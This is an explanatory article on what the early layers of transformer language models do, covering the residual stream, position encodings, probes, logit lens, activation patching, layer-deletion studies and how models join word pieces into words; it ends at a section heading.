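# What Early Layers Do in Transformers, and What That Means for Monitoring and Intervention

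## How a transformer's layers work, and how researchers find out what each one does

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and revises those vectors step by step in a stack of layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers. The usual kind, the decoder-only transformer, has a single task, which is to assign a probability to every possible next piece of a given text. The stack may have a dozen layers or close to a hundred. The layers mostly share one design, and engineers don't choose what each one does. That is determined during training, and researchers have to work it out afterwards.

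Research on the early layers, roughly the first fifth of the stack, covers how a model combines pieces of words, keeps track of position and retrieves associations that later layers use. This research also has practical uses, because anyone who wants to monitor a model's internals, or edit them to change its behaviour, has to choose a layer, and the right choice depends on what information is present at that depth.

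### One sentence through the stack

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a competent model continues with "Rome". A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units a model processes, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "Colosseum" might become "Col", "osse" and "um", making the prompt six tokens long. The model then looks up each token's starting vector in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per token in the vocabulary. At this point, the vector for "um" is the same as it would be in any other text, so it contains nothing about Rome or buildings.

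From here on, each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward network) transforms each position's vector without using the others.

The attention part consists of several parallel attention heads. Each head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. It scores each key by taking its dot product with the query, turns the scores into weights that add up to one with a function called softmax, and adds the values together in those proportions. It then writes the result into the stream at the current position. Heads in a decoder-only model can't use later positions, so the position of "Col" never receives anything from "osse" or "um".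 The whole name is first available at the position of "um", provided some head carries the other two pieces there.

The MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a kind of memory. Each column of the first matrix detects a pattern. The stronger the match, the more of the corresponding row of the second matrix the MLP adds to the stream. Once attention has gathered the pieces of "Colosseum" at "um", an MLP could respond to the combination by adding a vector that points towards Rome or Italy.

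Written out for position $i$ and layer $l$, with $x_i^0$ as the embedding, the update rule is:

$$m_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^l = m_i^l + \mathrm{MLP}^l(m_i^l)$$

The formulas leave out the rescaling that each part applies to its input before using it. Some models, such as the Pythia family, run the two parts in parallel, so the MLP works on $x_i^{l-1}$ instead of $m_i^l$. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who propose in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that layers fall into broad stages, note that the first MLP in such a model therefore depends only on the current token.

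After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position, "in", into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. "Rome" gets the highest probability only if some head has moved the relevant information from "um" to "in".

### Why a late layer can read what an early one wrote

Because every step is an addition, the rule unrolls into a plain sum. The vector at the end of an $L$-layer stack is

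$$x_i^L = x_i^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( \mathrm{Attention}^l + \mathrm{MLP}^l \right)$$

where each term stands for what that part wrote at position $i$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. To "read", a layer multiplies the stream by a matrix that picks out certain directions, and to "write", it adds a vector along certain directions. If layer 2 writes along a direction that no layer in between touches, layer 25 finds the same content there. Multiplying layer 2's output matrix by layer 25's input matrix even gives the strength of the link, as if the two were wired together directly. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights.

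A layer in between can also remove the content by writing the negative of what it read. The stream's limited space creates pressure to do so, since a model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions.

Layer 25 receives only the sum of everything computed so far, so it can't read layer 2's contribution separately. *Attention Residuals* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese lab Moonshot, argues that this dilutes early-layer information, because the sum grows with depth and each contribution becomes a smaller share of it. The report proposes replacing the plain sum with a weighted one, in which each layer learns how much to take from each earlier output.

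*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different change, in a pair of released models: several residual streams run in parallel, and the model mixes them between layers. With $X_l$ for the set of streams and $F_l$ for the layer itself, the update becomes

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

Here $A_l$ combines the streams into one input for the layer, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output back across them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. Findings from ordinary transformers may well hold for these newer designs, but researchers need to test whether they do.

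### How a model gets word order

Attention as described so far compares vectors without regard to their order, except for the rule against looking ahead. It would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" much alike, so designers supply position information separately.

The older method, used in GPT-2, is learned absolute vectors. The model learns one vector $p_i$ for each position during training and adds it to the token's embedding, so that $x_i^0 = e(t_i) + p_i$. Position is then part of the stream from the start, and any layer can use it. However, the model has no vectors for positions beyond its training length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on 4,000-token texts that fails at 8,000.

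Relative schemes encode the distance between two tokens instead. The most common is RoPE (rotary position embedding), which rotates the queries and keys inside each attention head just before their dot product and adds nothing to the stream. It treats each pair of their dimensions as a point on a plane and turns that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair number $\ell$, counted from zero, turns by $\theta_\ell = b^{-2\ell/d}$ per position, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $b$ is a constant called the base. The first pairs therefore turn quickly and the last ones very slowly. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000, according to the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026).

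This scheme is relative because rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so only the difference in rotation matters. In the Colosseum prompt, "in" is token 6 and "um" is token 4, so their rotations differ by $2\theta_\ell$. If a thousand tokens of other text came first, they would be tokens 1,006 and 1,004, and their rotations would still differ by $2\theta_\ell$. Some models rotate only part of each query and key. GLM-5 rotates 64 dimensions and leaves the other 192 unrotated, and the unrotated part can match on content at any distance.

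RoPE therefore gives a model the distances between tokens, but not a count of how far into the text it is. If a task needs that count, the layers have to compute it. One possible source is a head that attends evenly to every token so far, which gives the first token a weight of $1/i$ at position $i$. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) cites a proof that the first attention layer of a model with no position encoding can recover positions exactly.

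### Readable, used, needed

Localization is the claim that some function or feature belongs to particular layers or components. For example, "layer 5 handles landmarks" could mean three things. It could mean that information about the landmark is readable at layer 5, so an outside observer can extract it from the activations (the vectors the model computes as it processes a text). It could mean that the model uses the information there, so changing it changes the output to match. Or it could mean that layer 5 is needed, so the answer fails without it. Quite often one of these is true and another is false, and each measuring tool tests only some of them.

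Researchers test whether a property of the input can be read from one layer's activations by training a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict it. To probe for sentiment, a researcher collects the layer-5 vectors for a set of positive and negative sentences, trains the classifier to separate them, and scores it on sentences it has not seen. A good score shows that the information is present in a form the classifier can pick up, but not that the model uses it, as Ferrando and colleagues stress. The probe may also have learned the task itself rather than reading the answer from the model's activations. One check is to train a second probe on scrambled labels. If it scores nearly as well, the first probe's score is only weak evidence that the activations encode the property.

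The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer's vector, as if the model had skipped all the later layers. For example, applying it at the position of "in" after layer 20 would show whether "Rome" is already the top prediction. If the lens shows nothing meaningful in an early layer, that is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the lens only detects what already resembles a next-token prediction, and "this is the end of a building's name" may not. The lens also gives implausible results in some models, so researchers have trained a small correction for each layer.

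Sparse feature dictionaries are for cases where the researcher has no particular property in mind. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction or a curve in its activations, and a model may represent more features than it has dimensions, which leaves them overlapping. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions and tries to rebuild each activation vector $z$ from only a few of them. Its training minimizes

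$$\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the rebuilt vector, $h$ lists how strongly each direction is active, and $\alpha$ sets the price of using many at once. The vector at "um" might break down into a direction for famous buildings and another for Italy. The rebuilding is never perfect, and the part that the dictionary misses may matter to the model. On its own a dictionary is also evidence of readability only.

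To find out which activations a model uses, researchers intervene on them. One method, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the output of one component, such as an MLP. They then run the model on the Colosseum prompt, replace that MLP's output with the saved one, and check whether the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Patching can't detect components that treat both prompts alike, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Swapping the landmark finds components that process the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence finds those that process the language.

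The direction of copying matters too. With the Colosseum prompt as the clean one, copying from Louvre to Colosseum ("noising") tests whether the original activation was necessary for "Rome". Copying from Colosseum to Louvre ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to bring "Rome" back. Heimersheim and Nanda use a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show how the two tests can give different results. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings as important. Denoising identifies only the neuron's output, because restoring the head's output alone still leaves a wrong word where "Peace" should be. A study that used only denoising would therefore miss the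 first layer's role.

Researchers can also overlook early layers when they patch the whole residual stream. Patching it after layer 10 also copies everything that layers 1 to 9 wrote at that position. If the patch restores the answer, the information was present by layer 10, but any of the first ten layers may have produced it.

Ablation, the crudest method, tests whether a component is necessary. Researchers replace the component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and measure how much worse the model performs. For instance, they can zero out everything layer 1 adds and check whether the model still completes the prompt with "Rome". The stream still passes to the next layer, so this amounts to skipping layer 1. If the model fails, it is hard to tell why. The layer may have supplied information about the landmark, or something much more general, such as the fact that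 the text is English. Or the later layers may have received vectors unlike any they processed in training, a problem that using the average instead of zeros somewhat reduces.

Some models contain backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then do much of its work. Ablating a head that has a backup barely changes the answer, even though the model normally relies on that head. For reasons like this, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts evidence as strong only when several interventions agree: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect holds on examples that weren't used to find it.

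### Which layer is "layer 6"?

Papers number layers differently, and often without mentioning it. Heimersheim and Nanda count from zero, so their "L0H0" is a head in the first layer. Ferrando and colleagues count from one and keep zero for the embedding. Relative depth, a layer's position as a percentage of the total number of layers, puts both on one scale. Counting from one, divide the layer's number by the total. Counting from zero, add one first. For a model with 32 layers, such as the largest Pythia model that Lad and colleagues study, this gives:

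| Number, counting from one | Number, counting from zero | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3% |
| 6 | 5 | 19% |
| 7 | 6 | 22% |
| 16 | 15 | 50% |
| 32 | 31 | 100% |

Depending on how the layers are counted, "layer 6" of a 32-layer model is therefore 19% or 22% of the way through, either just inside or just outside the first fifth. In a 12-layer model such as the smallest GPT-2, a difference of one layer changes the position by eight percentage points.

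A larger source of confusion is that some papers count the attention part and the MLP part as separate layers. *Attention Residuals* and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) both do this, so a group of eight "layers" in the latter is four ordinary layers. Under this count, a 32-layer model has 64 layers, and its "layer 12" is the second half of ordinary layer 6. It also matters whether a paper measures before or after the layer it names, because the vector entering layer 6 contains nothing that layer 6 has computed.

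## Deleting and swapping layers

Running a model without one of its layers is the most direct way to see how much the others depend on it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) likens this to lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers infer what a brain region does from the abilities impaired by damage to it. Lad and colleagues based their proposal of broad stages largely on this method. The June 2025 revision of their paper covers 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models have 12 to 48 layers and at most 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

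### Removing or moving one layer

Lad and colleagues deleted layers by zeroing their output. They swapped neighbouring layers by running them in reverse order, for instance 1-2-4-3-5. Both swapped layers still run, but each receives input from the wrong point in the stack. They tested deletions and swaps at every depth in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using one million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They checked how often the altered model's top prediction for the next token matched the intact model's.

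The models kept 72–95% of their top predictions, without retraining, when layers away from the two ends of the stack were deleted or swapped. Swapping did less harm than deleting. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some layers can run in either order, which is plausible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If layers 3 and 4 hardly use each other's output, their contributions sum to nearly the same vector whichever runs first.

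Deleting or swapping the first layer severely damaged every model, regardless of size or family. The damaged models spread their probability thinly over many tokens rather than repeating one. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. The first layer is 8% of the layers in the smallest GPT-2 and 2% in the largest, so the damage from deleting or swapping it is weak evidence about the rest of the first fifth of the layers.

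### The four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues then looked for other signs that different depths do different work, and they propose four stages.

The first is detokenization, in which early layers combine neighbouring tokens into representations of whole words and names. Besides the collapse, the evidence is that attention in early layers falls mostly on nearby tokens and becomes less local with depth, and that some early heads gather the pieces of a long word at its last token. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) object in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that the decline in local attention is ambiguous, because less attention to the previous five tokens may just mean that a head takes in a broader set of tokens.

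In the next stage, feature engineering, the model builds more abstract properties of the text. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. It stayed low throughout, at roughly 53% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Over the same layers, the logit lens showed no confident next-token prediction, so word meaning seems to be readable well before the model settles on an output. But the peak doesn't show where the model uses the meaning. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compared the layer where a variable is most readable with the layer where deleting it does the most damage, and the two differed in every pretrained model.

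From around the midpoint, the logit lens's predictions move steadily towards the model's final predictions. Lad and colleagues call this stage prediction ensembling, because many neurons seem to contribute to the same output. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix gives its direct effect on each token's score. "Prediction neurons", which strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, first appear around the midpoint and become more common after it.

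Near the end of the stack, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber "prediction neurons", which raise them. The MLPs' output vectors are also largest there. Lad and colleagues call this last stage "residual sharpening" and tested it by running some layers twice. Repeating a block of five layers in the second half of the stack made the output more confident, and repeating layers at 80–90% depth also improved benchmark scores. The NeurIPS conference version (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) renames this stage "residual calibration" and presents the whole scheme of stages as a hypothesis.

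The midpoint is the best-supported boundary because several kinds of evidence agree on it. Lad and colleagues compared MLP outputs before and after layer swaps in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. Before the midpoint, a moved MLP's output resembled that of the layer it replaced. After the midpoint, each MLP's output stayed much the same wherever it was placed, which suggests more specialized work. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) also found two phases, using arithmetic with months, weekdays and clock times. Interventions centred on the input had larger effects in earlier layers, and those centred on the output had larger effects in later layers.

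The boundary between detokenization and feature engineering is much less clear because it depends on curves that change gradually. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may take different paths.

### How local the early layers are

If early layers mainly combine neighbouring tokens, distant text should have little effect on them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this while studying how models recall facts, after noticing that early layers seemed mostly to assemble names for later layers to look up. The team's stronger hypothesis was that, for every kind of token, the first 10–20% of layers process only recent tokens and later layers add distant context.

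The team took prompts from the Pile and ran the model on each one twice, once in full and once cut down to the last few tokens. They then compared the residual stream at the final token after each layer $l$:

$$s_l = \cos\left(x^l_{\text{full}} - \mu^l,\; x^l_{\text{cut}} - \mu^l\right)$$

Here $\mu^l$ is the average stream over all tokens. If it were not subtracted, any two vectors would look alike, because they all share a large component. A similarity of 1 would mean that the missing text made no difference to the direction of the vector. The square of the similarity is easier to interpret. A similarity of 0.9 has a square of 0.81, so if the stream held 100 independent pieces of information, the two versions would share about 81 of them.

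With five tokens left, the similarity was much higher in early layers than in later ones. It fell gradually from layer 0 (the first layer) to layer 10, then levelled off, apart from a rise in the final layer. A simple explanation could be that the current token's embedding dominates the stream and each layer makes a small change, so differences accumulate with depth. To check, the team cut other prompts down to the current token and the marker that opens every text. The similarity was then much lower, even just after layer 0. The first layer therefore already uses neighbouring tokens, which counts against Lad and colleagues' description of it as a function of the current token only.

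Google DeepMind calls the result a "soft specialisation" because the similarity in early layers was high but clearly below 1. Even with ten tokens of context left, it was usually not close to 1, so some distant context affects even the first layers. This fits what researchers know about particular heads, such as one in GPT-2 Small's first layer that detects earlier copies of the current token.

Similarity also varied widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. After layer 0, with ten tokens left, it was extremely high for most alphabetic tokens, which include word fragments. It was noticeably lower for common words such as "the" and "of", and lower still for punctuation. The team made its list of 23 common words by repeatedly looking for tokens with unusually low similarity, so the low similarity for those words partly reflects how they were chosen.

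The team's explanations are reasonable guesses. A fragment such as "osse" means little until the model has joined it to its neighbours, whereas "the" needs no joining, so the model can start working on its wider context at once. Some punctuation also seems to carry information about longer stretches of text. Earlier work found that a comma's vector can summarize the sentiment of the clause before it, which may be more than ten tokens long. Pronouns may also carry information about the person or thing they refer to.

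A drop in similarity may also be an artefact of cutting the prompt. Models sometimes use an early full stop or line break as a "resting position", where a head attends when it has nothing useful to copy, and the vector there becomes extremely large. Cutting the prompt can turn an ordinary full stop into a resting position, which lowers the similarity for a reason unrelated to distant context.

### What the second half of the stack adds

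The names of the four stages suggest that each part of the stack builds on the one before it. Csordás and colleagues looked for this kind of building in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. They skipped one layer $s$ at a time and measured how much the contribution of each later layer $l$ changed:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1} - \bar h_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}$$

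Here $h_l$ is the stream entering layer $l$ in the normal run, and $\bar h_l$ is the same stream in the run with the skipped layer. They kept the largest value over all positions and prompts because a layer might matter only rarely.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what many later layers wrote. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less but affected the next-token prediction about as much. They also tried skipping a layer only up to some position in the text and measured the effect on tokens after it. Skipping second-half layers this way had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that second-half layers mostly refine the current prediction and compute little that later tokens reuse.

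They also tested whether harder problems use more of the stack. Their "depth score" is an average of layer numbers in which each layer $l$ counts in proportion to its effect $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

$d$ did not rise with difficulty level in the MATH dataset or with the number of steps in multi-step factual questions, as it would if harder problems relied more on later layers. These tests used 20 examples per level. In a separate test, linear maps trained to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model worked best between layers at the same relative depth. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers, and it is a good reason to compare models by relative depth.

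Fixed depth may not be inherent to transformers. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems, and these models did use more layers for later steps of a calculation.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compared them with versions that had learned long step-by-step reasoning from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation. The tasks ran from everyday sentence completion (HellaSwag) through GSM8K to competition maths (AIME24). "Effective depth" is meant to mark the point where a model stops building features and starts refining its output, and Hu and colleagues define it in three ways. For the 32B models, which have 64 layers, the results were:

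| Effective depth is where... | Model | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layers switch from erasing features in the stream to strengthening them | Qwen2.5-32B | 69% | 73% | 73% |
| | distilled from R1 | 67% | 67% | 73% |
| the logit lens's distance from the final output falls below half its maximum | Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 91% | 94% |
| | distilled from R1 | 92% | 88% | 91% |
| the logit lens's top five tokens overlap with the final five by more than 0.3 | Qwen2.5-32B | 97% | 94% | 95% |
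| | distilled from R1 | 97% | 92% | 92% |

Neither harder tasks nor reasoning training consistently increased effective depth. Hu and colleagues infer that reasoning models do better because they work through longer texts rather than because they compute more deeply at each token. However, the choice of definition affects effective depth far more than the task or the training does, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. By one logit-lens measure, the distilled 1.5B model's effective depth was 7% on GSM8K but 75% and 89% on the other two tasks. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the same measure did rise slightly, from 75% on HellaSwag to 86% on AIME24, a difference of three layers, so it is safer to say that there was no large increase than that there was none.

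### Layers that average out each other's errors

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, offer an explanation for why models tolerate so much damage to their middle layers. They measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by similar, much smaller angles. This pattern held for about 99.6% of tokens. The rest hardly changed in the middle layers, and those that Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of documents. These results are evidence against each layer handling its own level of abstraction, because simple tokens would then stop changing in earlier layers than complex ones, and almost no tokens followed that pattern.

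In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer made a smaller change. One possible reason is that the layers follow a smooth path in finer steps. Another is that they behave like an ensemble, in which many similar estimators each make their own errors and the errors partly cancel. The two ideas predict different benefits from extra depth. Suppose that each of $\ell$ layers supplies $1/\ell$ of the required change, with an independent error $e_i$ of typical size $\sigma$. The combined error is then

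$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} e_i, \qquad |\varepsilon| \sim \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\ell}}$$

Close to the best possible output, the loss (the penalty for poor predictions) grows with the square of the error, so under averaging the part of the loss that depends on depth falls as $1/\ell$, and doubling the number of layers would halve it. For a smooth path, Liu and colleagues derive a typical fall of $1/\ell^3$ once training has converged. Toy networks matched both predictions. They then fitted about 200 data points from Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind built to study scaling, and found an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which is close to the averaging prediction of 1 and far from 3. However, the fit assumes that depth and width contribute separately to the loss, and they say they can't rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same scaling.

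If the averaging account is right, deleting a middle layer removes one of many similar estimates, and swapping two middle layers removes none. Stages could still exist, since Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups that do different jobs, with averaging within each group. Claims about a group of layers would then be safer than claims about a single middle layer. The first and last layers are exceptions under this account too.

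### From damage to function

None of this explains why deleting the first layer does so much damage. Lad and colleagues infer that the layer is an extension of the embedding, but the damage may come from the loss of the layer's work or from the unfamiliar inputs that later layers receive. This is a common problem with ablation. Deleting a layer also sets its output to zero, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out is an arbitrary value to the model, not a neutral one.

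Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts false information, for instance by making one input look like another, or like nothing in the training data. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x, a),\, M(x))\big]$$

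Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x,a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. Neither zero nor $a^*$ carries any information about the input, so any extra damage from using zero must be spoofing. Li and Janson tested this in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median attention head or MLP, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero. Replacing the output with its average did less damage than zero, but the best constant did a third as much damage as the average.

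Those figures come from single components on one narrow task, and the proportion for whole layers may be quite different. Still, they give us a strong reason not to use the damage from zeroing a layer to measure how much it contributes. Swapping layers has the same problem, because when layer 2 runs first, it receives raw embeddings, which it never did in training.

The first-layer collapse also has a rival explanation that doesn't involve joining words. In many models, a few tokens, often including the first, develop enormous values in a handful of dimensions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that these "massive activations" stay nearly constant across layers and work like extra built-in parameters. They appear within the first few layers, and zeroing even the largest few makes a model collapse, according to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally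 Robust* (2026). *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing only the first layer's MLP output at the start-of-text token in LLaMA3 8B stopped heads at every depth from concentrating their attention on that token. Deleting the whole first layer of such a model would remove this mechanism along with any word-joining. But this can't explain every case, because some models, including Pythia 410M, develop massive activations in more than one stage.

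*First Attentions Last* (2025) removed only the attention from one layer at a time in two GPT-2 models, with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Removing attention from the first layer hurt prediction far more than removing it from any later layer. This suggests that moving information between tokens is an important part of the first layer's work, as detokenization would require, though spoofing may inflate the damage here too.

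*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) skipped layers in protein sequence models, including ESM2, whose tokens are single amino acids. Skipping early layers usually disturbed later computation more than skipping late ones, though ESM3 was a partial exception. These models have no split words to rejoin, so sensitivity to skipping early layers can't by itself be evidence that those layers join words. It may only show that later layers depend on earlier ones.

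Small damage is just as hard to interpret, because whole layers can have backups, as some heads do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes later layers that compensate for an ablated one. The effects of deleting layers separately also don't sum to the effect of deleting them together. *Accordion* (2026) studied a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second run of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by a combined 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is a unit of prediction loss), but removing all three together raised it by only 8.07 thousandths. One likely reason is that removing a single layer leaves its neighbours with inputs that no longer fit.

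The choice of test also affects which layers look necessary. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored both on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to ready-made answers, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write its answer out, deleting middle and deep layers also caused large drops in score. On GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning, deleting any one of several layers cut accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. These layers included 6, 23 and 35 (numbered from zero), which are 19%, 67% and 100% of the way through the stack.

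This is compatible with the robustness that Lad and colleagues found. A model that keeps 95% of its top predictions still changes about five tokens in a 100-token solution, and a single wrong digit can make the answer wrong. It also fits the finding by Csordás and colleagues that late layers matter for the current token even though later tokens hardly use those layers' results.

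## Joining word pieces into words

Tokenizers often cut words into pieces that mean little on their own. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer cuts into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Before a model can use what it has learned about the word, it has to combine these pieces into one representation. This is detokenization, the first of Lad and colleagues' four stages. As with "Colosseum", the model can only finish combining the pieces at the last one.

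Deleting whole layers reveals little about how a model joins word pieces, because each layer does many things at once. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) describes the process in much more detail. It finds that in Llama 2 7B, a few attention heads in the second layer bring information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP in the same layer combines the two. The paper builds on three earlier studies.

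### Earlier evidence

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for whole words in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They took words that the tokenizer keeps in one piece, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". They then applied a version of the logit lens to the last piece, using the input embeddings instead of the unembedding matrix to find the current word rather than the next one. The nearest embedding matched the original word most often around layer 15, in more than 80% of cases.

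Many rare words and names have no single token to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues copied the vector at the last piece into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, about a fifth of the way through the stack, the model wrote out the full word up to 64% of the time. For 23% of the words, no layer's vector worked. Still, one vector was often enough to identify the whole word, and at a much earlier layer than with the logit lens. The two tests used different words, but the gap between their results is a good reason not to rely on a depth found with only one tool.

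Feucht and colleagues may have found another sign of the same process. They trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the token at a given position and the tokens just before it. At the last token of a name or multi-token word, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, but not at other tokens. In a name like "Star Wars", the probes soon can't recover "Star", or even "Wars", from the vector at "Wars". They call this erasure, and suggest that the model overwrites the pieces as it builds a representation of the whole.

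However, the probes were trained on ordinary text, so a drop in accuracy shows only that the information is no longer in its usual form. It can't have disappeared completely, since Kaplan and colleagues' model could often spell out a word from a vector like this. Erasure was also a poor way to list the units that a model treats as words. On Wikipedia text, 45% of the sequences it identified in Llama 2 7B were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% in Llama 3 8B. It also missed nearly all the words and names in the text.

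Neither study identifies the heads that do the joining. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found candidates from a model's weights alone, in the smallest GPT-2. This model adds a position vector $p_i$ to each token's embedding $e_i$. A first-layer head's attention score from token $i$ to an earlier token $j$ therefore multiplies out into separate terms (leaving out some rescaling):

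$$s_{ij} = e_i^\top W e_j + p_i^\top W p_j + e_i^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W e_j + \dots$$

$W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and the dots stand for two terms that depend only on token $j$ and its position. The first term measures how well two tokens go together, regardless of their positions. In one head, "iens" scored highest with "sap" and second highest with "Al", which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". Over the whole vocabulary, this head's scores picked out pairs that are common in web text, with an average AUROC of 0.88. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens.

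The first layer of this model (8% of the stack) can therefore find a word piece's likely partner nearby. But the scores only show where a head would attend, not what the model does with the information it copies from there.

### Measuring whether a join succeeds

Busigin and Pinter needed a way to tell whether a model had joined a particular word correctly. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they split words that also exist as single tokens, so that the whole word provides a reference. They define canonicity as the cosine similarity between two vectors near the end of the stack, one at the last piece of the split word and one for the whole word:

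$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(x^{\,n-2}_{\text{split}},\; x^{\,n-2}_{\text{whole}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of layers. Busigin and Pinter count from zero, so in Llama 2 7B this is layer 30, the second-to-last. They avoid the last layer because it reshapes the stream for next-token prediction. A canonicity close to 1 means the model ends up in nearly the same state as if it had received the whole word.

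They also found that canonicity matters for the model's behaviour. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction after the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

Whether a join succeeds depends on both pieces, so Busigin and Pinter built pairs of words that share one piece and differ in the other. In one same-ending pair, "po"+"or" reaches a canonicity of 0.91 for "poor", but "err"+"or" reaches only 0.48 for "error". Both runs start from the same embedding at the position of "or", so any difference there must come from the earlier piece through attention.

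In same-beginning pairs, the two words share their first piece. For example, "fo"+"lder" succeeds (0.94) and "fo"+"od" fails (0.51). Attention copies from the same piece in both runs, so the difference should come mainly from how the MLPs process the last piece. Busigin and Pinter used 6,409 same-ending and 6,254 same-beginning pairs for Llama 2 7B.

### The two steps in the second layer

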